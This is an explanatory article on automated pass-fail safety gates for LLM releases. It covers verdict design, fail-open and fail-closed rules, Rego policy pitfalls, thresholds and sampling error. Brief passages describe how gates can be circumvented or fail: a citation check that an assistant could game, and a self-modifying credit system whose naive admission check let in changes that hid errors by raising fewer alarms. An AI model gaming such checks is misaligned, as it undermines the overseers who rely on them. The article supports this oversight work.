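# Automated Pass-Fail Safety Gates in Enterprise Model Deployment Pipelines

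## What a deployment gate is and where it sits

A deployment gate is an automated check in a software delivery pipeline that can stop a new version from moving to the next stage. Software teams have long used gates to keep broken code away from customers. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now also use them to check new models, prompts and agents. An agent is an LLM program that acts through tools, for instance by looking up an account or issuing a refund. A safety gate tests for harmful behaviour, such as leaking personal data, giving advice the company is not licensed to give, or obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

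The candidate is the version up for release, and the baseline is the version now in production. Promotion means moving the candidate to the next stage.

### One change, from commit to production

Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant on a model rented from a supplier. Much of the assistant's behaviour depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each customer message. One line forbids any talk of investments. Customers find the refusals abrupt, so a developer rewords the line to tell the assistant to explain the bank's products in general terms and pass questions about what to buy to an adviser. The developer doesn't change any program code. The new wording could still lead the assistant to recommend a particular fund, and personal investment advice is regulated in many countries.

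The developer saves the edit as a commit, a recorded change to the team's shared files, and opens a pull request, which proposes merging it into the main copy. Under continuous integration, teams merge small changes often and a server runs automated tests on each one. These tests can include a first gate. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, published a worked example in June 2026 for its evaluation tool EvalHub. A pull request that changes the models folder, the prompts folder or the evaluation's own settings starts a job that tests the model and waits up to an hour for the result. If the model misses the required scores, the EvalHub command ends with exit code 1, and any code other than zero signals failure. The server then marks the check as failed, and blocks the merge if the repository's rules make the check compulsory.

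The list of folders matters as much as the tests. If the bank kept its prompt in a database that staff edit through a web page, the rewording would reach customers without starting the job.

After the merge, a build step assembles an artifact: the fixed bundle that every later stage will deploy. For the bank it contains the prompt, the application code, the model's name and settings, and the configuration of the document search. The artifact goes into a registry, a store that keeps each version alongside its test results. A gate at the registry can refuse any artifact whose results are incomplete. (Whether the artifact in the registry is really the one that passed the tests is a problem for digital signatures.)

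The next stage is staging, a copy of the production environment without customers, where the assistant can use its real tools on dummy accounts. Tests here can be slower and more expensive than those on a pull request. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for a marketing assistant built from several cooperating agents. After each merge to the main copy, the pipeline fetches the build, runs every question in a test bank, records each step the agents take, computes five measures and issues a decision. The measures are task success, retention of context over a long exchange, response time, safety, and the share of answers that cite a source where one is needed.

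If the bank's candidate passes in staging, it goes to a canary, a release to a small share of customers. A gate here determines whether that share grows. If the canary goes badly, the bank rolls back, returning all traffic to the previous artifact. Some companies practise continuous deployment, in which every version that passes its gates goes to full production automatically. Others require a person to approve the last step.

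Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a small prompt change made the company's programming assistant perform worse. To make a new model less wordy, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the company shipped the line on 16 April 2026. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop that the earlier tests had not covered, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt, and it has promised to roll out gradually any change that might reduce capability.

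### What counts as a gate

It helps to think of a gate as a function: evidence goes in, a verdict comes out, and the rule that connects them exists before the evidence does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, writes this down formally. The gate *G* takes two inputs. One is the set of verdicts from the individual test scenarios. The other is a coverage score *C* between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the agent's repertoire (its tools, its decision paths, the models it must run on) the tests exercised. The output is one of three decisions:

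- deploy, if the whole test suite passes and *C* is at least a chosen minimum;
- block, if the suite fails;
- manual, if the suite is inconclusive or *C* falls below the minimum.

The second input is easy to overlook. Under this rule a perfect score on a thin set of tests does not release anything.

A team that keeps the inputs can rerun such a function later and get the same answer. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built on this principle for an IT consulting firm that assesses clients' document-search assistants. The firm's consultants have to defend each decision they sign, so every run stores a fixed copy of the test data and settings.

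Three other controls resemble a gate. One is a runtime guardrail, which acts on a single request. If a customer of the bank tries to extract someone else's balance, the guardrail suppresses that answer and the assistant keeps serving everyone else. A gate acts on a whole version, before it reaches most users. The same code can do both jobs. Zeloni and colleagues run guardrail rules for personal data, secrets and injected instructions over their test cases, and the gate uses each rule's result as additional evidence.

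A monitor tracks a model in production and reports what it detects. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that existing tools can already detect a shift in a model's outputs but leave harder questions open: which shifts matter to the application, how large a shift is tolerable, and what happens beyond that limit. Before a gate can run, someone must answer these questions in a form that a machine can apply.

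Human review is the most flexible of the three, since a reviewer can weigh considerations that no rule covers. It is also slow, and reviewers may disagree. Most of the designs in this literature combine human review with an automated gate, which handles clear cases and passes the rest to reviewers.

### Kinds of verdict

The simplest gate returns pass or fail. This suits continuous integration systems, which read exit codes, but it forces a result even when there is too little evidence to justify one.

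Bhardwaj's remedy is a third verdict, "inconclusive." Suppose the rule requires an agent to succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At 100 trials with the same success rate, the interval still extends below 85%. The lower end rises above 85% only at around 200 trials, and the verdict becomes a pass. A plain pass-or-fail rule would have released the agent after 50 trials, even though its 90% success rate could easily have been luck.

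Maiorano also uses three verdicts but defines them differently. PROMOTE means that all five measures meet their thresholds. ROLLBACK means that at least one has fallen below 70% of its threshold, and the pipeline rejects the build. The name is a little misleading, because the rejected build is still in staging and there is nothing in production to roll back. HOLD covers narrow misses, which go to an engineer. The middle verdict therefore reflects how bad the result is, whereas Bhardwaj's reflects how uncertain it is. A team adding a third verdict should know which of these it wants.

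Zeloni and colleagues use four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. A test case is not evaluable if it produced no measurements. One blocked case blocks the whole run. Otherwise, one case that needs review or is not evaluable sends the run to manual review. Certain failures, such as leaked personal data or a missing source document, block the run even if someone has mistakenly configured that check as observe-only.

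Even when a gate returns more than two verdicts, the pipeline may reduce them to pass or fail. Bhardwaj maps deploy, block and manual to exit codes 0, 1 and 2, and notes that integration servers treat every non-zero code as a failure unless someone configures 2 as a warning. Without that configuration, the three-way gate becomes a two-way one, and developers see the same failure whether the verdict means "we need more trials" or "this is broken".

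### When the evaluation service is down

Every gate also has a rule, often unwritten, for what happens when it cannot return a pass or fail. Suppose the bank's evaluation service crashes while the reworded prompt is waiting to merge. The gate fails open if the pipeline lets the change through, and fails closed if the pipeline holds the change until the service returns.

Red Hat's example in effect fails closed. Its first step checks that the evaluation service is reachable and exits with code 1 if it is not, which stops the job before any test runs. But an outage and an unsafe prompt produce the same code, so a developer must read the logs to tell them apart. A separate "not evaluable" verdict removes that ambiguity.

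The case for failing open comes from a neighbouring field. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, lets operators install a policy check that inspects changes to the cluster before they take effect. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, a manual page for one such tool, explains that it fails open by default. While the checking service is down, nothing enforces the rules, and a later audit is supposed to find any violations. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends the same for checks that cover every kind of resource. Styra has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the monitoring product that would find the violations, but the danger of failing closed is real. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training course, describes an outage in which a fail-closed check went down and then blocked the changes needed to restart it.

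That argument applies only partly to model releases. The Kubernetes check blocks everything, including repairs. A promotion gate holds back one candidate while the baseline keeps serving customers, so when the bank's gate fails closed, it usually just delays a friendlier prompt until Monday. Failing closed is the better default here. The exception is a candidate that fixes something already hurting customers. For that, a company needs an emergency route with a named person responsible for it more than it needs a gate that fails open.

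A partial outage is more dangerous than a total one because it is harder to notice. If a service answers half the test cases and drops the rest, a script that averages only the returned results will produce a normal-looking score, and the pipeline will fail open without anyone having intended it.

### Why models are harder to gate than code

An ordinary software test compares an output with the right answer. Bhardwaj observes that this assumes the same input always gives the same output, which is not true of LLMs. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the model picks each word or word fragment by a weighted random draw. But outputs can vary even when a team turns the draw off. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that a supplier processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly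 alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned probabilities kept fluctuating around an average. One run of a test therefore proves little, and the gate has to be based on rates measured over repeated runs.

The next difficulty is that nobody has fully specified what the model should do. Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google pointed out in *The ML Test Score* in 2017 that the behaviour of a system that learns from data depends on that data and cannot be specified in advance as a program's can. The problem is worse with a rented LLM because the supplier publishes no behavioural specification for a customer to test against. Chishti and colleagues conclude that the deploying company must write its own. Their example, for a code-writing assistant, requires a pass rate above 95%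 on database tasks, perfect formatting of structured output and no security violations. The bank could write a similar specification for investment questions, but its gate would still test only the behaviours someone had thought to list.

A gate that starts on a commit does not run when a supplier changes the model without one, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that customers have no guarantee against such changes. The best measurement of how often they happen comes from Chauvin and colleagues. Every hour for more than four months, they queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which suppliers serve models) and compared the probabilities of the first output token from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten suppliers, or a little under one per endpoint per year.

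The changes were unevenly distributed. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) uses a dated OpenAI model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as its example of an endpoint that could change while keeping the same label, but Chauvin and colleagues tracked that model from June to December 2025 and detected no change. The true rate may be higher, because they flagged only large shifts, and only at endpoints that reveal probabilities. Their method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two suppliers they asked about specific changes said they could not share details.

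Other evidence for silent change is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues say the comparison used explicitly different versions. Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a change in the supplier's infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and ordinary randomness would also explain the result.

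A company can respond by running its gate on a schedule as well as on commits. This works properly only when the supplier releases the new model under a new name, so the company can test it before switching. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the altered model is already answering customers by the time the tests run, and the gate can't block its release. The remaining options are those in Chishti and colleagues' workflow: adapt the prompt, revise the process around it, or fall back to another model.

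### Origins, and how well researchers have studied the practice

The idea of gating a learned model is older than LLMs. *The ML Test Score* set out 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine-learning systems, based on Google's experience with products such as ad click prediction. One test is recognisably the modern gate, requiring an automated system to inspect the model's quality after training and before any real traffic, and either "bless the model or veto it". Other tests require a canary release, the ability to roll back, and separate checks on important slices of the data, so that a 1% global gain cannot hide a 50% collapse in one country.

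Breck and colleagues also surveyed several dozen Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them had adopted. They assumed that a team using their rubric trained its own model, often continuously, and could inspect the training data. A bank that rents an LLM can do neither, but it can still use the veto, the canary and the rollback.

The best overview of later research is a systematic review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026). MLOps means the practices that keep machine learning running in production. The review covers studies that turn principles such as fairness, safety and accountability into working parts of a pipeline. It includes 44 primary studies, found through a search of 2,590 database records, citation tracing and a search of recent conferences. Several describe gates. One design again follows the fail-closed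 rule, so a model moves forward only if the required evidence exists and satisfies written policies. Another adjusts strictness to risk, so a high-stakes model needs fairness tests and human approval while a minor one faces lighter checks.

The field lacks evidence that these designs work. Many of the 44 studies propose an architecture or a prototype, but few evaluate one in realistic production or over a long period. The review also cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories, which found that developers had adopted lightweight tools for tracking experiments far more than tools for validating or monitoring deployed models. The reviewers agreed only weakly on which full papers to include (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. The review covers all kinds of responsible-AI mechanisms, so only some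 of the 44 studies concern gates.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional software tests in 87.3% of them. Evaluations, benchmarks or something like adversarial testing appeared in 49.7%, and tests specifically for injected instructions or similar attacks appeared in 5.1%. These figures are based on files in the repositories, so they do not show how many of the tests can block a release.

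Maiorano's study is one of the few that follow a gate through real releases. It covers 38 runs in four weeks, across more than 20 internal versions of a single system that was still in staging. The gate rejected two builds. Maiorano treats both rejections as confirmed because the gate would have promoted the builds if it had ignored missing citations. This shows that missing citations triggered the rejections. Determining whether the builds would have misled anyone would require a judgement made independently of the gate.

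## From safety requirement to threshold

Teams must set a gate's rule before they see the evidence, and the rule usually starts as a sentence that software can't apply. Suppose the bank's privacy officer writes that the assistant must not reveal another customer's data. Turning this requirement into a threshold takes several steps, and each step loses part of what the officer meant.

### From a sentence to a number

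The first step is to define the requirement's terms. This means deciding whether "data" includes the bare fact that someone is a customer, whether the other holder of a joint account is "another customer", and whether the assistant may confirm a balance that the caller has guessed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes recording these decisions in a behaviour contract, a versioned document that lists what an agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline for lack of evidence. Each rule keeps a permanent identifier so that tests can refer to it. A business owner approves the whole contract, and the gate tests only what the contract covers.

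The next step is to list situations. Song asks for four kinds: ordinary, borderline, hostile, and those in which a supporting system fails. At the bank, a customer might ask for their own balance, the holder of a joint account might ask what the other holder spent on a personal card, a caller might claim to be a customer's son and demand a statement, or the identity service might time out in the middle of a conversation. The list will omit any situation that its writers did not think of.

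Each situation then becomes many test cases, with different wordings and dummy account records. A program can generate dozens per situation, though Song wants experts to check them before a release depends on them. At least two experts should label a sample independently, because lasting disagreement usually means the rule is ambiguous. Suppose the bank ends up with 400 cases. Hostile requests might make up a quarter of them but only one in ten thousand real conversations, so a 1% failure rate on the tests is not an estimate of how often the assistant will leak data in production.

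The test also needs a way to judge each answer. A simple program can search for an exact match to the other customer's account number, which the test's author planted in the dummy records. It will miss a disclosure such as "she has a little under two thousand pounds", so teams add a grader, a program that scores outputs and is often an LLM. In Song's scheme, a case must pass both the exact checks and the grader. If the grader returns no verdict on a safety rule, the case fails.

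The metric loses more detail. If the bank counts the share of cases without a leak, a leaked first name counts the same as a leaked year of transactions. An assistant can also score 100% by refusing every request. Song therefore tracks a second rate, avoidable abstentions, which counts the cases where the agent refused or called in a person although it had the evidence and authority to answer. A candidate has to stay within limits on both rates.

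The last step is to set a numerical threshold. "Must not" becomes "in no more than x% of these 400 cases", and x is sometimes above zero, which may surprise the privacy officer, who meant "never".

### Release rules as code

Policy as code means writing such rules in a form a program can evaluate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for any policy that changes often, because teams can then version, test and deploy the policy like other software. A change to a threshold becomes a commit with an author and a date. One of the designs that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed also links each legal obligation to a technical control, an executable check and the evidence the check produces.

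The usual tool is Open Policy Agent, a free policy engine with its own language, Rego. The pipeline hands the engine a file of structured data, here the test results, and the engine returns a decision. The pipeline still has to act on it. A rule for the bank could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.cases_run == 400
    input.leaks == 0
    input.pass_rate >= 0.95
}
```

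All the lines inside the braces must hold. If any line fails, the rule has no value and the default applies, so the candidate stays where it is. The same happens if the results file has no entry for leaks, because Rego treats the missing value as undefined, which makes the line fail.

Many teams write the rule the other way round, listing violations and allowing anything that has none:

```
violation contains "leak" if input.leaks > 0

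allow if count(violation) == 0
```

Now a missing entry has the opposite effect. The first line is undefined, so the set of violations stays empty, its count is zero, and the engine allows the release. Adding a default of false does not help, because the second rule has succeeded. A crashed test job can therefore open a gate that its author expected to fail closed. The introductory example in Open Policy Agent's documentation has this structure, which is reasonable there because it looks for faulty servers in a list that is known to exist. A release gate should also require proof that the tests ran.

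The `--fail` option in the engine's command-line tool returns an error exit code when the answer is undefined. A rule that defaults to false always has a defined answer, so a pipeline that relied on this option alone would treat a refusal as success.

Policy files can also require human approval for some decisions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing AI across a company, includes a sample rule that lets a detection model move forward only when a model risk validator approves. Song also prohibits an optimiser that proposes prompt changes from altering the criteria used to score it.

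### Floors, margins and vetoes

Most release rules combine a few basic forms. A floor is a threshold that the candidate must meet regardless of the baseline's score. A non-regression margin is the largest drop from the baseline that the gate allows. A veto blocks the candidate for a single critical failure, even if its average score is high.

The model analysis library in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, supports the first two under the names "value threshold" and "change threshold". One sample configuration requires a score of at least 0.7 and allows a drop of no more than one ten-billionth, which in practice means none. *ADR 005 Relative Thresholds*, a design note for the small open-source testing tool Assay, pairs a minimum of 0.80 with a maximum drop of 0.03.

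Pairing a margin with a floor is useful because a margin alone permits slow decline. If each release becomes the next baseline, a system that starts at 0.95 can lose 0.03 five times in a row and reach 0.80 without failing the comparison, but the floor stops a sixth drop. With only a floor, a system could fall from 0.95 to 0.81 in one release and still pass.

A drop also needs a unit, either percentage points or a percentage of the baseline. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a rule that blocks a canary from expanding if its error rate is more than 2% above the baseline's. If the baseline fails on 1% of requests, the limit could be 3% (two percentage points higher) or 1.02% (2% higher in relative terms). MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking models, has separate settings for absolute and relative change, but the comments in its code example swap the two descriptions. With a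 baseline accuracy of 0.80 and a value of 0.05, the absolute setting requires an accuracy of 0.85 and the relative one 0.84.

More importantly, MLflow's settings specify how much better the candidate must be, whereas a non-regression margin specifies how much worse it may be. This works for a team retraining a model to make it more accurate, but it suits the bank poorly, because the reworded prompt is meant to make refusals friendlier, not to lower the leak rate. If the baseline leaked nothing, the relative setting can even make release impossible. When lower is better and the baseline is zero, MLflow requires the candidate to score slightly below zero, and a leak rate can't be negative.

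A comparison is also valid only if both model versions are tested on the same cases. When a team adds harder cases, the candidate's score will fall for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Song handles this by treating the revised test set as a new version and rerunning the baseline on it.

A veto exists because averages forgive. Here is an invented result for 1,000 privacy cases, where a pass means that the assistant helped the caller and leaked nothing:

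| Caller | Cases | Baseline passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole account, writing in English | 800 | 768 (96%) | 792 (99%) |
| Sole account, another language | 150 | 144 (96%) | 147 (98%) |
| Joint account | 50 | 48 (96%) | 40 (80%) |
| All callers | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 979 (97.9%) |

The candidate model meets a 95% minimum and beats the baseline by almost two points, but it fails one in five joint-account cases. Those cases make up only 5% of the total, so a 16-point drop on them lowers the average by 0.8 points, and gains on the other cases more than offset that.

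Applying the same 95% floor to each row would block this candidate. *A Unified Policy Architecture* includes a sample policy, with illustrative numbers, that similarly denies promotion if the false-positive rate in the worst segment exceeds 6%, whatever the overall rate. A veto is stricter and would block the candidate if even one of the ten joint-account failures exposed a former partner's new address.

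Song makes the same point with hypothetical figures for an agent that approves product reviews. A prompt edit raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent starts approving 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data. The example's counts add up to 95.5%, which makes the average even more misleading. Under Song's rule, the three failures block the edit. A repaired version must leak no personal data and do at least as well as its predecessor in every category.

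A gate can enforce a threshold for each group only if the pipeline records results by group. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 open-source projects that use fairness, privacy or explanation libraries. The projects' developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance and rarely kept subgroup results, even though their use of these libraries showed an interest in the subject.

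### Deriving the threshold from costs

In principle, a company can calculate where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the candidate is unsafe, given the test results. Let H be the loss from shipping an unsafe candidate and D the loss from blocking a safe one, and suppose that correct decisions cause no loss.

Shipping goes wrong only if the candidate is unsafe, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking goes wrong only if the candidate is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Blocking is cheaper when

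pH > (1 − p)D

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(D + H) > D, so the company should block when

p > D / (D + H)

If an unsafe release costs fifty times as much as a needless block, H = 50D and the threshold is 1/51, or about 1.96%. The company should block a candidate that is 98% likely to be safe, because its 2% chance of being unsafe is slightly above the threshold.

This is a standard result. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that a classifier should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *The threshold model revisited* describes the medical version of the threshold as the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not.

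The 2% threshold applies to the probability that a candidate is unsafe, which is not directly connected to the share of test cases it fails. Relating the two requires knowing how accurate the tests are. Suppose that one candidate in ten is unsafe, and that the test suite catches 80% of unsafe candidates and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 unsafe and 855 safe ones will pass. A candidate that passes therefore still has a 20/875, or 2.3%, chance of being unsafe, and the company should block it. If the suite caught 90% of unsafe candidates, the chance would fall to about 1.2% and a pass would be enough to justify a release. The cost ratio thus also affects how accurate the tests must be.

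The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of H. In a credit-scoring example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the costs are given: accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the threshold is one in six. Release decisions rarely come with such a figure. The cost of a data leak depends on how many customers the version reaches before anyone notices, what the regulator does, and whether newspapers report it. A company that has never had such a leak has no past losses to base an estimate on. Much of the harm also falls on customers, and how much of that to include in H is a moral choice. The threshold is 9% if H is ten times D, but 0.2% if H is five hundred times D.

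Doctors have the same trouble. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians usually weigh harm against benefit by intuition. Companies tend to fall back on substitutes. One is to set the floor somewhat below the scores of past versions that caused no complaints. Another is to use the terms of a contract, if the bank has promised a corporate client a certain error rate or response time. A third is to use the company's risk appetite, a statement by its senior management of how much of a given risk it will accept.

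The formula is still useful for checking these substitutes, because a team can also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harm it implies. A team that ships whenever the chance of a serious problem is under 10% is acting as though a bad release were nine times as harmful as a needless delay. Few managers would agree that a leak of customers' accounts is only nine times as harmful as a delay.

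### Maiorano's gate in full

The thresholds in the gate that Maiorano built for a marketing assistant come largely from past performance. The gate uses minimums for four measures and a maximum response time, and doesn't compare results against a baseline. The table lists each rule, its automatic rejection line at 70% of the threshold, and the scores from all 38 runs.

| Measure | Needed for promotion | Automatic rejection | Range over 38 runs |
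|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept over a long exchange | at least 90% | below 63% | always 100% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds | unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | below 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers with a source, where needed | at least 80% | below 56% | 50–100% |

Before the study, the assistant had completed about 92–95% of its tasks, and Maiorano set the minimum at 80% to leave room for new features. The source requirement was also set at 80% for the same reason, after earlier coverage of 88–95%. Maiorano based the response limit on observations of colleagues, who gave up on answers that took longer than 15 seconds. The 95% safety threshold is based on a general appeal to responsible practice, with an allowance for borderline questions.

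Only the first two runs were rejected, and in both, only 50% of the answers that needed a source had one. The next run scored 100% on that measure. The other 36 runs all ended in promotion, so the study provides no evidence on how well the middle verdict, referral to an engineer, works.

A build could fail a third of its safety tests, including attempts to extract personal data, without being rejected automatically, though an engineer would have to review it before it could go forward. The 95% floor for promotion matters more than this rejection threshold, because it lets the pipeline promote a build that fails one safety test in twenty without human review. Maiorano describes the floor as close to zero tolerance, but 34 of the 36 promoted runs had a safety score below 100%. The other two used a reduced suite of 13 tests.

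Across more than 20 versions of the assistant, the safety score also changed only when the question bank did. Every run with 59 tests scored 97%, every run with 88 scored 98%, and every run with 106 scored 96%. The same few tests may have failed every time, or the filter that handles hostile messages may have stayed the same. Either way, the score did not distinguish one build from another, and none of the verdicts changed when Maiorano recalculated them without it.

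Checking for sources makes sense for a marketing assistant that might otherwise invent figures, and it has some bearing on safety. But the test is shallow because the gate checks only for a sign that the answer cites something, and Maiorano acknowledges that an assistant could game this. Testing whether the source supports the claim would require a separate measure, which Maiorano suggests adding for legal work. For medical uses, Maiorano would raise the safety floor to 99%.

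The published pseudocode wrongly treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time. It would have rejected ten of the 38 runs, eight of them only because the assistant answered in under 10.5 seconds, and held the other 28. A response time of 20 seconds would have passed. The logged verdicts show that the real gate did not work this way, but a team that copied the pseudocode would reproduce the error. To prevent this error, TensorFlow and MLflow both ask the user to declare whether higher or lower values are better.

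### Zero tolerance and noise

For rules on safety, authority and abstention, Song requires every test case to pass all k repeated trials, with k between 3 and 5. The measure, called pass^k, is the share of cases that pass all k trials, and Song borrows it from a benchmark for agents that use tools. Song reasons that an agent which leaks personal data in one trial out of five will leak it in production too.

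The requirement tightens quickly. If an agent handles a case correctly with probability s on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes all k with probability s^k. For a whole set of N cases the probability is s^(Nk). With 20 safety cases, the chance of a clean sheet is:

| Success rate per trial | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
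| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

An agent that behaves correctly 99 times in 100 will usually fail this gate at k = 5. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent can fail no more than about one trial in 950, compared with one in 190 at k = 1. Expanding the set of safety cases makes the gate harder to pass in the same way as adding trials. With 200 cases and k = 5, even an agent that behaves correctly in 99.9% of trials passes the gate only 37% of the time.

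Ordinary quality thresholds are also hard to interpret unless k is stated. Song suggests that 95% of routine cases should satisfy pass^k, which requires a success rate of about 99% per trial at k = 5 and about 98.3% at k = 3.

These figures assume that every case is equally likely to fail, but real failures often cluster in particular cases. If 5% of cases always fail and the rest never do, the score is 95% at any k. If every case fails 5% of the time, the score at k = 5 is 77%. Repetition therefore helps expose intermittent failures but adds nothing when a case always fails. Repetition is also slow. Maiorano's largest suite, 133 tests run one after another, took about 13 minutes, so running each test five times would take over an hour.

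Developers are also more likely to retry when a gate is strict. If the 99% agent has a 37% chance of passing and the developer can restart the job freely, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 75%, so a pass^k rule has to count failed attempts too.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses a different rule for a simulated credit pipeline that screens customers and flags those who need a compliance review. When a regulator reinterprets a rule, the system proposes changes to its own instructions and settings. Each change must meet two conditions to pass an admission gate. It must reduce the type of error that prompted it by a statistically significant amount, and the new version may get wrong no more than 0.5% of the past cases that the current version gets right.

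Akhtyamov considered a limit of zero and found that it could not be met. The simulation flips 2% of all outcomes at random to represent execution errors, so when a change affects many cases, a few previously correct answers will turn wrong by chance. In one worked example, a zero limit would have rejected the correct repair, which cut false alarms by 26 percentage points but broke 21 old cases (0.31%). Akhtyamov attributes those 21 failures to noise.

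Even with the tolerance, the gate still stopped the changes it was meant to stop. Earlier in the same run, it rejected a proposal to ignore official designations, such as a listing on a sanctions register, when screening. The proposal would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, but it would also have reversed 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) by clearing people the system should have flagged.

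Over 90 simulated runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on a held-back half of the historical cases. Akhtyamov also ran the system with a naive check that admitted any change that reduced visible errors in recent traffic. That version admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged, because it had reduced false alarms by raising fewer alarms overall. The contrast between the two versions is stronger evidence than the real gate's clean record, because the held-back cases came from the same stream and labelling rule as the cases the gate used.

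Even a 0.5% limit was sometimes too strict. When the new interpretation required a large change to the screening logic, the gate rejected the exactly correct version 24 times and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. Raising the limit to 1% let the system recover in all 10, with no harmful admissions. Akhtyamov concludes that a fixed tolerance does not separate noise from regression, and proposes one that grows with the number of cases a change affects.

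The expected answers in the test set mattered more than the tolerance, because a gate enforces the requirement as it stood when someone last labelled the cases. When Akhtyamov left the historical cases labelled under the old interpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times.

The simulation did not include a language model, and the noise problem is worse with a real one. Akhtyamov applied the same random flips to the old and new versions, so an unchanged copy would show no regressions. Two runs of an LLM do not share their randomness. With independent flips at the same 2% rate, an unchanged copy would get about 2% of the previously correct cases wrong and fail a 0.5% limit every time.

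Song offers no measurements showing that a working agent can meet a 100% requirement at k = 5. One of the two case studies in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* tests ordinary code without an LLM, and the other uses invented numbers.

The two rules are compatible because they cover different cases. Akhtyamov's tolerance applies to all of the thousands of past decisions that the system got right, most of which are individually minor. Song's absolute rule applies to a short list of prohibited actions, and Song accepts 95% elsewhere. A company can apply a veto to the short list and a tolerance, set above the measured noise, to everything else.

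The veto is realistic mainly where something other than the model enforces the rule. Song wants ordinary code outside the model to authorise every action the model proposes. If the bank's account lookup returns only the logged-in customer's records, the assistant cannot reveal another customer's balance however the request is worded, and a test of that lookup should pass every time. Where the model's own judgement is the only safeguard, as when it must explain a fund without recommending it, the model will sometimes fail. A 100% requirement there will either block most releases or, with few enough test cases, let candidates pass by luck.

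## Sampling error and reused test sets

Chance affects results under ordinary thresholds as well as absolute ones. A test set is a sample of what customers might ask, and a different sample would have produced a different score. When a candidate's true pass rate is close to the threshold, the choice of cases can determine whether the candidate passes.

### Scores near the threshold

Suppose the bank requires a pass rate of 95% on 200 test cases, and a candidate would pass 96% of all requests of this kind. This candidate should be promoted, and on average it fails only 8 of the 200 cases, while the rule allows 10. But the number of failures varies from sample to sample, and by the binomial distribution, the gate has an 18% chance of blocking the candidate because it fails 11 or more.

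False passes are more common than false blocks here. A candidate with a true pass rate of 94% should fail, but it has a 34% chance of passing with 10 or fewer failures. With 1,000 cases, the chance of a false block falls to about 5% and the chance of a false pass to about 10%.

The same problem appears in a run published by Langfuse, a software vendor. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate built on Langfuse's software. Claude Sonnet answered 150 questions about company filings and scored 81.3% on numerical accuracy. The gate required 85%, so the run failed, and De Jesus presents the failure as a problem caught before release.

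A score of 81.3% means 122 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval, which the post doesn't give, runs from about 74% to 87% and includes the 85% threshold. A system whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would score this low in about one run out of eight. The result therefore doesn't show that the system's true accuracy is below 85%, though failing the run may still be the right policy, since the bank could reasonably demand proof of 85%.

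It also reports that a specialised prompt raised Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 100% on a smaller sample of ten questions, a difference of one answer. However, De Jesus uses the small sample only for demonstrations and accepts only full runs as evidence for a review.

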